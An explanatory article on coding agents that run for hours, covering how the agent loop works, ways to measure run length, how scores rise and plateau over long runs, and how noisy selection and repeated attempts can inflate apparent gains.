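# Coding agents that run for hours: what hundreds of iterations reveal about capability, and how to measure it

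## What is a long autonomous run, and how does it differ from a long task?

A coding agent is a language model that works towards a goal in software by calling tools, such as a terminal or a code editor, and reading the results. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features, speed up slow programs and build new ones from a written description. Most of these jobs take minutes, but some agents now work on one task for hours or days without human help. In early 2026, a developer gave OpenAI's agent Codex an empty project folder and a specification for a graphic design tool, then left it to work. According to OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Codex ran for about 25 hours, used about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

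That was a long run, but not necessarily a long task. People who write about agents often treat the two as the same.

### One iteration, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it continues or stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a description of the available tools and some facts about the computer. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness carries out each tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a final message.

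A job that the Chinese company Z.ai set its model GLM-5.1 in 2026 shows what happens inside that loop. The model had to make a vector database (a program that finds the stored items most similar to a query) answer as many queries per second as possible. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* reports that GLM-5.1 started from a skeleton program with empty functions and had tools to edit, compile, test and profile the code. Profiling means measuring where the program spends its time.

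In a made-up example of one cycle of such work, the model runs the profiler and finds that most of the time goes into comparing vectors one number at a time. It requests an edit to compare eight numbers at once, then a build. The compiler returns an error, which the model fixes with a second edit, and the second build succeeds. The tests pass, so the model runs the speed benchmark, which shows 12% more queries per second. It keeps the change and looks for the next bottleneck. If the speed had dropped, it would have restored the old version.

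That is seven tool calls and one iteration. An iteration is one cycle of changing the work, testing it and reading the result. GLM-5.1 ran 655 iterations and made more than 6,000 tool calls on the database, or about nine calls per iteration. Many testers instead count "steps" or "turns", which usually mean one reply from the model plus any action it triggers, so a limit of 50 steps might allow only five or six iterations of this kind.

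A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final stop. Its budget is the limit on tool calls, tokens, hours or money. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind a widely used coding test, published a harness whose core is a single short Python class. The harness's loop normally ends when the model issues a command to submit its work or when the run reaches its step limit or dollar limit.

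At the end of the run, a grader (the tests, program or person that decides whether the work succeeded) assigns a result. This result measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a case in which a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% on the same problems.

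Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, including its own output. Because the harness keeps adding tool output to the prompt, a run of several hundred calls can fill the window. The harness then has to shorten the history or start a fresh agent from notes.

### Four ways to measure length

When people call an agent's work "long", they could mean the time a skilled person would need for the same task, the agent's wall-clock time, the number of steps it takes, or the number of tokens it uses. These four measures are only loosely correlated.

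The first causes the most confusion because of a well-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the human working time of tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty, so a five-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours. The agent may spend far less time on the task. A researcher who helped lead the original work, writing for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's account of the 25-hour Codex run blurs the distinction by using METR's trend to frame a story about how long an agent kept going.

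METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they have less to look up. So a task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent an hour or two. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary with the setup and the company that serves the model. This is a good reason to distrust clock time as a measure of ability, since the same agent finishes sooner on faster servers without being more capable.

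The gap is much wider in an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In its MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild existing programs without access to the source code. One program, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours, for $251. At 40 working hours a week, the human estimate comes to between 80 and 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times the length of the run. The range is wide because estimates of human time are often guesses for tasks this large.

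A run can also be long when its task has no defined length. daily.dev's *GLM-5.1*, a summary of Z.ai's announcement, mentions a run in which the model spent eight hours building a Linux-style desktop that works inside a web browser. That task has no length in METR's sense, the time a person would need to complete it, because a desktop can always take another feature or more polish.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of the period, at nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but still concludes that people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle.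 That may well be true, but the gap between 42 minutes and five hours is poor evidence for it, because the time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in one hour, which would remove most of the gap.

Token use grows faster than the number of steps because the harness sends the whole history again each time it queries the model. Suppose that every step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 steps the history holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. After 200 steps the total is about 20 million, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends, and explains that caching removes most of the extra computing, because the provider can reuse its earlier work when a new prompt begins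 with exactly the same text as the old one. Token totals from different publishers may therefore not be comparable if only some of them include the tokens that are read again.

A run's cost depends more on how many tokens it uses than on how long it lasts. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes another MirrorCode run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, which is less than $6 an hour. An agent waiting for a slow build or a long test uses time but no tokens, so a time limit and a spending limit can stop the same agent at quite different points.

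Even the human measure needs a rule about what counts as one task. METR counts solving 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the work without talking to each other. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent could run for a month on the maths problems without ever needing what it learned from one to solve another.

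### Tasks with a finish line, and tasks without one

How much extra time helps depends on the task. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang et al., 2026) separates closed-ended coding tasks, where an answer is right or wrong and a program can check it quickly, from open-ended ones, where answers are scored on a continuous scale and nobody can efficiently prove that a given answer is the best possible. It shows that a small change can turn a closed-ended task into an open-ended one. For example, a simple method can find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. If there is a limit on how many cables may meet in any one town, finding the exact best answer becomes infeasible on a large map. Different approaches then give results of different quality, and a solver can keep trying to improve its result.

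Some tasks, such as fixing a bug or rebuilding a program so that it passes a given set of tests, have a defined end. Extra time can turn a failure into a success on such a task, but once the agent has succeeded, more time adds nothing. Across a set of these tasks, the share that an agent solves rises with the time budget and then levels off. A task like "make this database as fast as possible" has no defined end. Every further hour might raise the score, so any score a tester records is the best result reached before the run stopped.

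Open-ended tasks do not always lead to long runs. He and colleagues ran three agents on 40 tasks, ten from each of four sources. On ALE-bench, a collection of optimisation problems from programming contests, all three agents averaged more than 100 turns and 3 million tokens. Runs were short on ordinary contest problems, which have right answers, but they were also short on FrontierCS, a set of problems that is just as open-ended as ALE-bench by the paper's own measure. Ten tasks per source is a small sample, but an open-ended task seems only to make a long run possible, since the agent can decide at any point that its answer is good enough and stop.

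Runs with a finish line can also be long, as with gotree and the 19-day run. A person can add a finish line to a task that has none. The developer behind the 25-hour Codex run wrote files that divided the design tool into milestones, each with its own checks, and included a "done when" list for the whole project. Codex had to repair any failed check before it moved on. The run's length depended partly on the model and partly on what the developer wrote in those files.

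### Why early coding tests could ignore the question

The best-known coding test of 2023 to 2025 was SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report from a popular Python project and checks its fix with the project's own tests. These jobs are short. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a cleaned-up set of 500 problems. Human annotators judged that 196 of them would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Brand and Denain counted just three that would take more than four hours. The fixes are also small. In the sample studied for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the human-written solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

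Agents either solved such problems quickly or didn't solve them. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper behind an influential early harness, limited each run to $4. With GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, successful runs took a median of 12 steps, and 93% of them finished before reaching the limit. The paper concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much. This was a fair inference about that model on those bugs, but testers soon applied it generally. In August 2025 SWE-bench allowed $3 and 250 steps per problem, and reported that most models succeeded well before step 50. Vals AI, a company that tests models, set its cap at 150 steps after looking at the most steps that any of the harder problems had needed. Testers had little reason to let the models of the time run longer. In its notes on *GLM-5*, Z.ai says that its own earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then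 stalled, even when given more time.

In SWE-bench's 2025 results, GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept solving more problems until about step 100. Stopping both models at step 30 would have overstated GPT-5's performance relative to Claude Sonnet 4. On small bugs, a limit of 250 steps avoids this problem for a few dollars, because it gives both models enough steps to reach their best scores.

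No such remedy is available on bigger tasks. Many coding tests cap spending at about $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI. A $10 cap would have stopped the gotree run at about 4% of its total cost, and the tester would have recorded a failure, though the agent went on to rebuild the whole program. On the vector database task, where no result is final, the cap would have determined the score. Results on tasks like these therefore depend on when the run stopped, whether or not the tester reports it.

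## Do coding agents keep improving over hundreds of iterations?

On tasks with a numeric score, the strongest models of spring 2026 kept improving their results for hundreds of iterations or for 12 hours. They made most of their gains early, though, and on some tasks the extra hours didn't raise their scores.

The best-known evidence is three demonstrations of long runs that Z.ai released with GLM-5.1 in April 2026. In July, ByteDance published a study of 134 tasks, which provides a firmer basis for general conclusions.

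### A vector database in 655 iterations

In Z.ai's vector-database task, speed counted only if the answers stayed accurate. A vector database stores each item as a list of numbers, and similar items have similar lists. Comparing a query with every stored item is sure to find the closest matches, but it is slow. Faster programs skip most of the comparisons and miss some matches. The task required a recall of at least 95%, which means a program had to find at least 95% of the true closest matches.

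The benchmark's standard rules give a model 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score under those rules, 3,547 queries per second, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* (Zhipu AI is Z.ai's older name). Z.ai removed the 50-turn limit for GLM-5.1 and let the model decide when to submit a version and what to try next. By the end of the run, its database answered 21,500 queries per second.

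The speed rose in steps. GLM-5.1 would tune one design for a while with little effect, then change the design and jump to a new level. Zixuan Li of Z.ai showed these levels in a talk, Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*:

| Change | How the program worked afterwards | Queries per second | Gain over the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by cluster | Compared the query only with items in the nearest clusters, and stored each number in half the space | 6,400 | – |
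| One thread per query | Stopped splitting single queries across several processor threads | 10,400 | 63% |
| Two-stage search | Scored candidates roughly, then rescored a shortlist accurately | 13,400 | 29% |
| Shorter shortlist | Sent fewer candidates to the accurate stage | 15,500 | 16% |
| Two levels of clusters | Grouped clusters into regions and searched only the most promising regions | 18,400 | 19% |
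| Rough choice of clusters | Used low-precision numbers to choose clusters, and searched slightly more of them to keep recall up | 20,300 | 10% |
| Early pruning | Skipped weak clusters before scanning them | 21,500 | 6% |

Many of the intermediate versions were no faster or fell below 95% recall. VentureBeat reports that GLM-5.1 diagnosed the recall failures and adjusted its settings to recover the lost accuracy. The model kept measuring its results and switched to another method when tuning stopped helping. Clustering, low-precision arithmetic and rescoring a shortlist are all standard in vector search, so the run is not evidence that the model invented new methods.

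The timing of the changes matters more for test design than the final speed. VentureBeat reports that the agent switched to clusters at iteration 90 and introduced the two-stage search at iteration 240. At about nine tool calls per iteration, the switch to clusters came after roughly 800 calls, far beyond the standard 50 turns, though a model that knows it has only 50 turns may try its best ideas sooner. The database had reached 62% of its final speed by iteration 240, and the remaining 415 iterations made it another 60% faster.

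Accounts of this run give three different multiples, because each starts from a different baseline:

- **About 6 times** compares GLM-5.1's final result with the 3,547 that Opus 4.6 reached in 50 turns. Both the model and the budget differ, so this figure can't show what the extra time was worth.
- **6.9 times** comes from Z.ai's documentation, which measures from "the initial production version". That implies a start of about 3,100 queries per second. If this was GLM-5.1's own first working version, the figure describes the growth within the run.
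- **About 3.3 times** comes from Li's talk, which has the speed rising from 6,500 to 21,500. This leaves out the gain from the switch to clusters.

The 3.3 figure is the safest measure of what the later iterations added, since both of its numbers clearly come from the same run. But a single run can't show how often GLM-5.1 would do this well.

### Four models on the same GPU problems

Z.ai's second demonstration, on KernelBench Level 3, is a better comparison because four models worked on the same 50 problems with the same turn limit. In each problem, the agent gets a complete machine-learning model written in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and has to make it run faster on a graphics processor (GPU) without changing its output. According to VentureBeat, each problem had its own GPU and a limit of 1,200 tool-use turns.

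The score is the geometric mean of the 50 speedups, which is the 50th root of their product. This keeps one very large speedup from dominating the result. Claude Opus 4.6 finished at 4.2x, GLM-5.1 at 3.6x, Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.8x and GLM-5 at 2.6x. PyTorch's automatic optimiser reached 1.49x at its strongest setting.

GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 stopped improving first, at about 800 to 900 turns according to Li's chart. VentureBeat reports that GLM-5.1 still made useful progress after 1,000 turns, and The Decoder notes that Opus 4.6 still had room to improve at the end. So the 1,200-turn limit probably lowered the scores of the two leading models, but not those of the other two.

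This chart seems to conflict with Z.ai's claim, in its notes on *GLM-5*, that extra time doesn't help its earlier models. On KernelBench, GLM-5 plateaued after about 800 turns, 16 times the standard 50-turn limit on the vector-database task. A tester who relied on Z.ai's description and stopped GLM-5 at turn 50 would have missed much of what it could do.

How long the models kept improving also did not determine which one was better. Opus 4.6 beat GLM-5.1, although both were still improving late in the run. In his talk, Li called "the longer, the stronger" a misconception and said Z.ai wants later models to get as far in five or ten rounds as current ones do in hundreds.

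VentureBeat reports that an independent audit checked the solutions for benchmark exploits, and that the solutions worked on arbitrary new inputs. This makes it less likely that the late gains came from exploiting the benchmark. However, the audit covered only the solutions, and Z.ai ran the tests itself.

### Eight hours on a desktop with no score

On the web desktop task, GLM-5.1 had no numeric score to improve. Z.ai gave it no starter code and no further instructions while it worked. The example prompt in Li's talk is to build a web-based copy of Linux with more than 50 working apps, and the model chooses the apps. According to Z.ai, most models given such a request build a taskbar and a few placeholder windows, then report that the job is finished.

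Z.ai therefore ran GLM-5.1 in a loop, with the model reviewing its work after each round and deciding what was missing. The results included a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor, a calculator and games, according to The Decoder. Li's slide gives a total of more than 50 apps in eight hours.

This is evidence only that GLM-5.1, with a loop that kept it working, could add features for eight hours and still end with a program that ran. Without scores for the intermediate versions, nobody can tell whether the eighth hour improved the desktop as much as the first. The run also lasted that long partly because the loop pushed the model past the point where others stop.

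The number of apps an agent builds is a poor measure of how good its work is. One example is the web browser that Cursor produced in early 2026 by running hundreds of agents, powered by GPT-5.2, for a week. The agents wrote more than three million lines of code, but The Decoder cites an analysis that ranked this code among the worst 5% of software systems its reviewers had evaluated. Z.ai itself says that getting agents to reliably assess their own work on tasks without clear metrics is an unsolved problem.

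When GLM-5.1 came out, no one had independently evaluated the three demonstrations. Gertlabs, which ran an early outside test, wrote on Hacker News that the model's one-shot results were more impressive than its work as an agent, though Gertlabs was still collecting samples.

### 134 tasks for 12 hours each

Three months later, *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a larger outside test, ran five models, including GLM-5.1, on 134 tasks for 12 hours at a time. Of these tasks, 36 involve software engineering, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language. Another 39 involve science or machine learning, and the rest cover optimisation, mathematical proofs, professional documents and games. Experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The researchers planned three runs for each model on each task, but technical failures left some combinations with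 fewer.

The agent can test its own work any number of times. It can also submit a version to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness restarts agents that stop early, so the study measures how much a model can gain from 12 hours of work, not whether it would work that long without being restarted.

These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

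| Time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 hours | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 hours | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

All five models were still improving after two hours, but four of them had already reached about three quarters of their 12-hour score. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours two and four and 0.4 points between hours ten and twelve.

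GLM-5.1 is the exception, which fits Z.ai's description of the model fairly well. Its score rose by 44% between hour two and hour twelve, while the other four models' scores rose by 31% to 33%. It also gained the most in the last two hours, though only 0.9 points. But it started from a lower level, and its score after 12 hours was still below Opus 4.8's after two.

The five models ranked in the same order at every point in the table. A two-hour test would therefore have ranked them correctly on average across many tasks, but it would have understated what each could reach.

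### The curve and how far to trust it

Zhu and colleagues worked with best-so-far curves. Such a curve plots the best result reached up to each point in a run, so it can never fall. When they averaged the curves over all 134 tasks, each model's average closely followed one formula:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the average score after $t$ hours, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that level, and $\beta$ controls how sharply it rises. If $S_{\max}$ is 60, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 53 after eight. From the midpoint on, each doubling of the time adds less than the one before. The formula is called log-sigmoid because it traces an S when the time axis is logarithmic.

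$R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the data a formula accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. Over 12 hours, it averaged 0.998 across the five models. The researchers also followed four models on 80 tasks for 28 hours and two models on 18 tasks for 72 hours, and $R^2$ was at least 0.993 for every curve. The evidence ends at 72 hours, and there is much less of it for runs that long than for 12-hour runs.

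The 0.998 figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the average of 134 curves that can only rise is bound to be fairly smooth, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can follow many smooth curves. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.39 points. Three other S-shaped formulas had errors of about 0.40, so the data barely distinguish between them, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A straight line against the logarithm of time did worse, at 0.72. The study gives good evidence that average gains shrink and the scores start to level off, but only weak evidence for this exact formula.

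The researchers also used the first 6.5 hours of each curve to predict the rest, with a typical error of less than one point. But scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours six and twelve, so an error of one point could be a sizeable part of the rise.

Zhu and colleagues prefer the log-sigmoid because they can derive it from a simple model of how agents make progress. They treat a task as a network of small pieces of score, in which each piece the agent has earned makes some of the others easier to earn. In a software task, for example, a program that runs at all makes later debugging possible. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned so far. Early on, the agent has little to build on because $x$ is small. Late in the run, little remains to earn because $1-x$ is small. If help spreads evenly through the network, the rate of progress depends on the product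 of the two:

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta x(1-x)$$

The equation uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. Solving it gives the formula for $S(t)$. A given proportional increase in time brings the most progress at the halfway point, where $x(1-x)$ is 0.25. At 90% of the attainable score, the product is 0.09, so the same proportional increase brings roughly a third as much progress.

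The theory's weak point is its assumption that help spreads evenly. If a task has a bottleneck, such as a proof step that blocks everything after it, the score can stay flat for hours and then jump. The paper lists this as a case where the theory should fail. It also warns that $S_{\max}$ is not a hard ceiling, because a longer run might open up approaches that were previously out of reach. So a curve fitted to 12 hours of data is a poor guide to what an agent would achieve in a month.

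### What the average hides

The smooth curve describes many tasks together, while individual runs look much more like Z.ai's staircase. In one *EdgeBench* task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw detector data. An early version scored 42.8, and the score reached about 52 after four hours. The agent then found that its model of the two orbiting black holes was the main source of error. Fixing this raised the score to 59.7 within an hour, the largest jump of the run. The final score was 67.0. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised the best score by at least 0.1 points.

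Between jumps, an observer would have had trouble telling whether this agent's progress had paused or ended. A rule such as "stop after an hour without improvement" is therefore risky for a single run, even though it might reduce the final results only slightly on average.

Repeated runs can also differ a lot. *EdgeBench* includes a vector-search task much like Z.ai's, with a minimum recall and a score based on queries per second. GLM-5.1 averaged 38.3, with a standard deviation of 17.5 between runs. GPT-5.5 varied even more, while Opus 4.8 averaged 59.7 with a standard deviation of 2.1. These scores are not comparable with Z.ai's figures, but the spread is a reason to be careful with Z.ai's single chart, since another run of the same model could have ended well below 21,500.

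A best-so-far curve can also rise by luck, since more attempts mean more chances of a good one. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours per task, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so this model, at least, built on its earlier work.

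### When more time brought nothing

On one science task in *EdgeBench*, a simulation of the interface between two materials, all five models still scored zero after 12 hours. An agent needs some partial success to build on, and none of them found any.

Agents can also get stuck partway. On a set of proofs about when computer programs halt, five models each made three 12-hour runs, and all fifteen runs ended with the same partial score of 15.0. This suggests that the agents all completed the easier part of the task and then met the same obstacle. On another task, writing a program that processes streams of data, all five models got full marks, after which more time could not raise their scores.

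A high average score can hide a complete failure on one task. Opus 4.8 had the highest overall average, but it scored zero in all three runs of a task that involved adding new components to PocketBase, an open-source server program. GPT-5.5 averaged 62.5 on the same task and GLM-5.1 averaged 61.1. Opus 4.8 might eventually have succeeded with more than 12 hours.

People may keep improving where agents stop. *EdgeBench* describes a 2026 study by Mang and colleagues in which agents plateaued while strong human contestants continued to improve on the same long coding-contest problems. This suggests that some of the plateaus came from the agents rather than the tasks. The study covers only a small number of tasks of one kind, so it can't show that agents have a general limit.

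### Newer models

Plateaus measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next. On KernelBench, Opus 4.6 kept improving on problems where its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had stalled.

Zhu and colleagues measured improvement over a shorter period, recording how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks chosen because models made similarly weak first attempts. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained roughly eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Based on the leading models at each date, they estimate that this rate of improvement doubles about every three months. Newer models did not always submit more versions, but a larger share of their submissions set a new best score.

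This trend shows that newer models improve faster in the first two hours, but not that they keep improving for longer. They may even plateau sooner. The estimate is also based on only 18 tasks and eight months of releases, which is little data for a claim about exponential growth.

The published results for GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, are final scores. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that the model comes within one percentage point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a set of engineering projects that take hours or longer. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks include building compilers, it reaches only half of Opus 4.8's score. We can use final scores to compare how far the models got, but not to tell whether GLM-5.2 had stopped improving or ran out of time.

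## Does the gain come from a longer run or from more computing?

An agent that runs for twice as long also uses about twice the computing, so a score that rises with running time doesn't by itself show that the agent is good at long work. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve an agent's harness, scores rose as the budget grew from 24 to 48 hours, but the number of iterations also doubled, from 10 to 20, as did the number of steps, from 500 to 1,000.

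An agent may score higher after a long run for several reasons. It may have had more attempts, or its best score may be the luckiest of many noisy measurements. The harness, which is the software around the model, may have added planning or testing that the model would have skipped. Or the agent may have learned something in the third hour that it used in the eighth. Only this kind of learning would make persistence a capability in its own right. A tester can produce the other gains by allowing more attempts, measuring each version only once or changing the harness.

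### The luckiest of 600 measurements

Suppose an agent writes 600 versions of a program that are all equally fast, and times each version once. Timings vary a little, for example because the computer is also doing other work. If this noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, version $k$ has a measured speed of $\mu + \sigma Z_k$, where $\mu$ is the true speed and $Z_k$ is a standard normal draw. The agent keeps the version with the highest measurement. With $K$ versions, that measurement is on average

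$$\mu + \sigma\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)]$$

All $K$ draws fall below a value $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single draw does. For 600 versions, this probability is one half when $\Phi(z) = 0.5^{1/600} \approx 0.99885$, so the median of the highest draw is $z \approx 3.05$. The mean is slightly higher, about 3.1, because the highest draw sometimes lands far above its median. With 1% noise, the chosen version therefore looks about 3% faster than it is, although the agent has improved nothing.

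The effect grows slowly with the number of versions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) give $\kappa$ as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. They warn that the common shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ holds only for large $K$, and even at 600 it gives 3.6 instead of 3.1. Because the effect grows slowly, a best-so-far curve made of pure noise climbs quickly and then flattens, just like the curve of an agent whose real progress is slowing.

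Selection among noisy measurements can explain a small gain more easily than a large one. A sixfold speed-up like GLM-5.1's is a gain of 500%, and selection among 600 equal versions could produce it only if the noise were about 160% of the true speed, which would make the timer unusable. But with 1% noise, selection alone would produce a gain of about 3%, three times the size of a claimed 1% gain. With 2% noise, it could produce about 6%, as large as the last step in GLM-5.1's run, though only some of that run's 655 versions competed at that level, so the effect there would probably be smaller.

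In practice, some versions really are faster than others, and then only part of the winner's lead is luck. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true speeds and $e$ that of the noise. If both are normal and independent, Hu and Tang's model gives an average overstatement of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

If $s$ and $e$ are both 1%, the best of 600 versions looks 4.4% faster than the average version, and half of that lead is real.

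Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items, and the researchers then checked the result on 600 unseen items. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, the loop's score on 16 items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on unseen items fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. Hu and Tang did not test coding agents, but an agent that tunes a program against a handful of tests selects its versions in much the same way.

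The remedy is to measure the first and final versions again in trials that weren't used for the selection. With 1% noise and 20 new timings of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3%, small enough to check a 1% gain. Timing the old inputs again can't show whether the agent has tuned its program to them, so the tester also needs new inputs. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 unused items were enough to remove the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

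### One eight-hour run against four two-hour runs

Suppose a two-hour run succeeds 20% of the time. Four independent runs all fail with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%, so at least one succeeds 59% of the time. An eight-hour run must therefore succeed more than 59% of the time to show a benefit from continuity. One that succeeds half the time is a worse use of eight hours than four two-hour runs, even though it succeeds far more often than a single two-hour run.

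Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, turn this into a general rule. For a method that succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$ per attempt, they calculate

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

If the budget allows many attempts, the best choice is to repeat the method with the highest value. With cost measured in hours, that value is 0.112 for the two-hour run and 0.087 for the eight-hour run with a 50% success rate.

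The 59% figure holds only if a grader can pick out a successful program. Without a grader, the user has four programs and no reliable way to choose among them. The 20% must also be the chance of success on this particular task. If it is an average over many tasks, the agent might always solve a fifth of them and never solve the rest, in which case repeated runs would add nothing.

Real agents are closer to that extreme than the simple calculation suggests. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs on software issues and found that attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way. Their measure of this clustering, which is 0 if attempts at one task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks and 1 if they always agree, was between 0.71 and 0.82. If the chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a common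 assumption for such data, clustering of 0.77 cuts the 59% to about 27%. Testers should therefore run the short attempts instead of calculating what they would achieve, because the calculation may set too high a standard for the long run to beat.

Srinivasan and colleagues also replayed the records to see whether agents should abandon unpromising runs. Within the same token limit, continuing a run solved more tasks than restarting from scratch in 216 of 224 combinations of settings. Restarting discards exploration that has already used tokens, and after 20,000 tokens none of the predictors could distinguish good attempts from bad ones on the same task. However, these runs had limits of around 75,000 to 100,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 13 million that Codex used in its 25-hour run.

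### Equal budgets, different winners

In 2024, people seemed much better than agents at using extra hours. METR's RE-Bench gave both groups the same seven machine-learning research problems, such as speeding up a GPU program. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

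However, METR got the 32-hour results by adding up the time of separate attempts and keeping the best score, so no agent or person worked that long without a break. The human attempts lasted eight hours each, so the experts' gains between hours two and eight came from continuous work. The gains at 32 hours came from having several people try.

By mid-2026, at least one agent could also benefit from continuity. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in the *EdgeBench* comparison of long and short runs. *EdgeBench*'s tasks differ from RE-Bench's, so we can't say how much of the human advantage remains.

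Other comparisons at equal budget give mixed results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave three models five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The attempts were either independent or a chain in which each attempt revised the one before. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) covers contest programming, where a model either checked and refined one answer or produced several separate ones. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), the task was to rewrite mathematical descriptions of problems so that a solver program runs faster, and the score is the number of problem instances that improved. The scores below are comparable only within a row:

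| Comparison | Budget | Continuing | Separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EdgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 hours | 43.0 | 36.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, with test results | 5 attempts | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, without test results | 5 attempts | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* | 160,000 tokens | about 0.49 | about 0.45 |
| *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* | 5 candidates | 102.8 | 101 |

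Feedback seems to explain part of the difference. Revising worked better when Wang and colleagues showed the agents the test results after each attempt. Without those results, agents revised using their own judgement and barely improved on a single attempt, which scored 68.2. The *EdgeBench* agents also had outside feedback. But the contest-programming result fits this pattern less well, because the model had to check its own answers.

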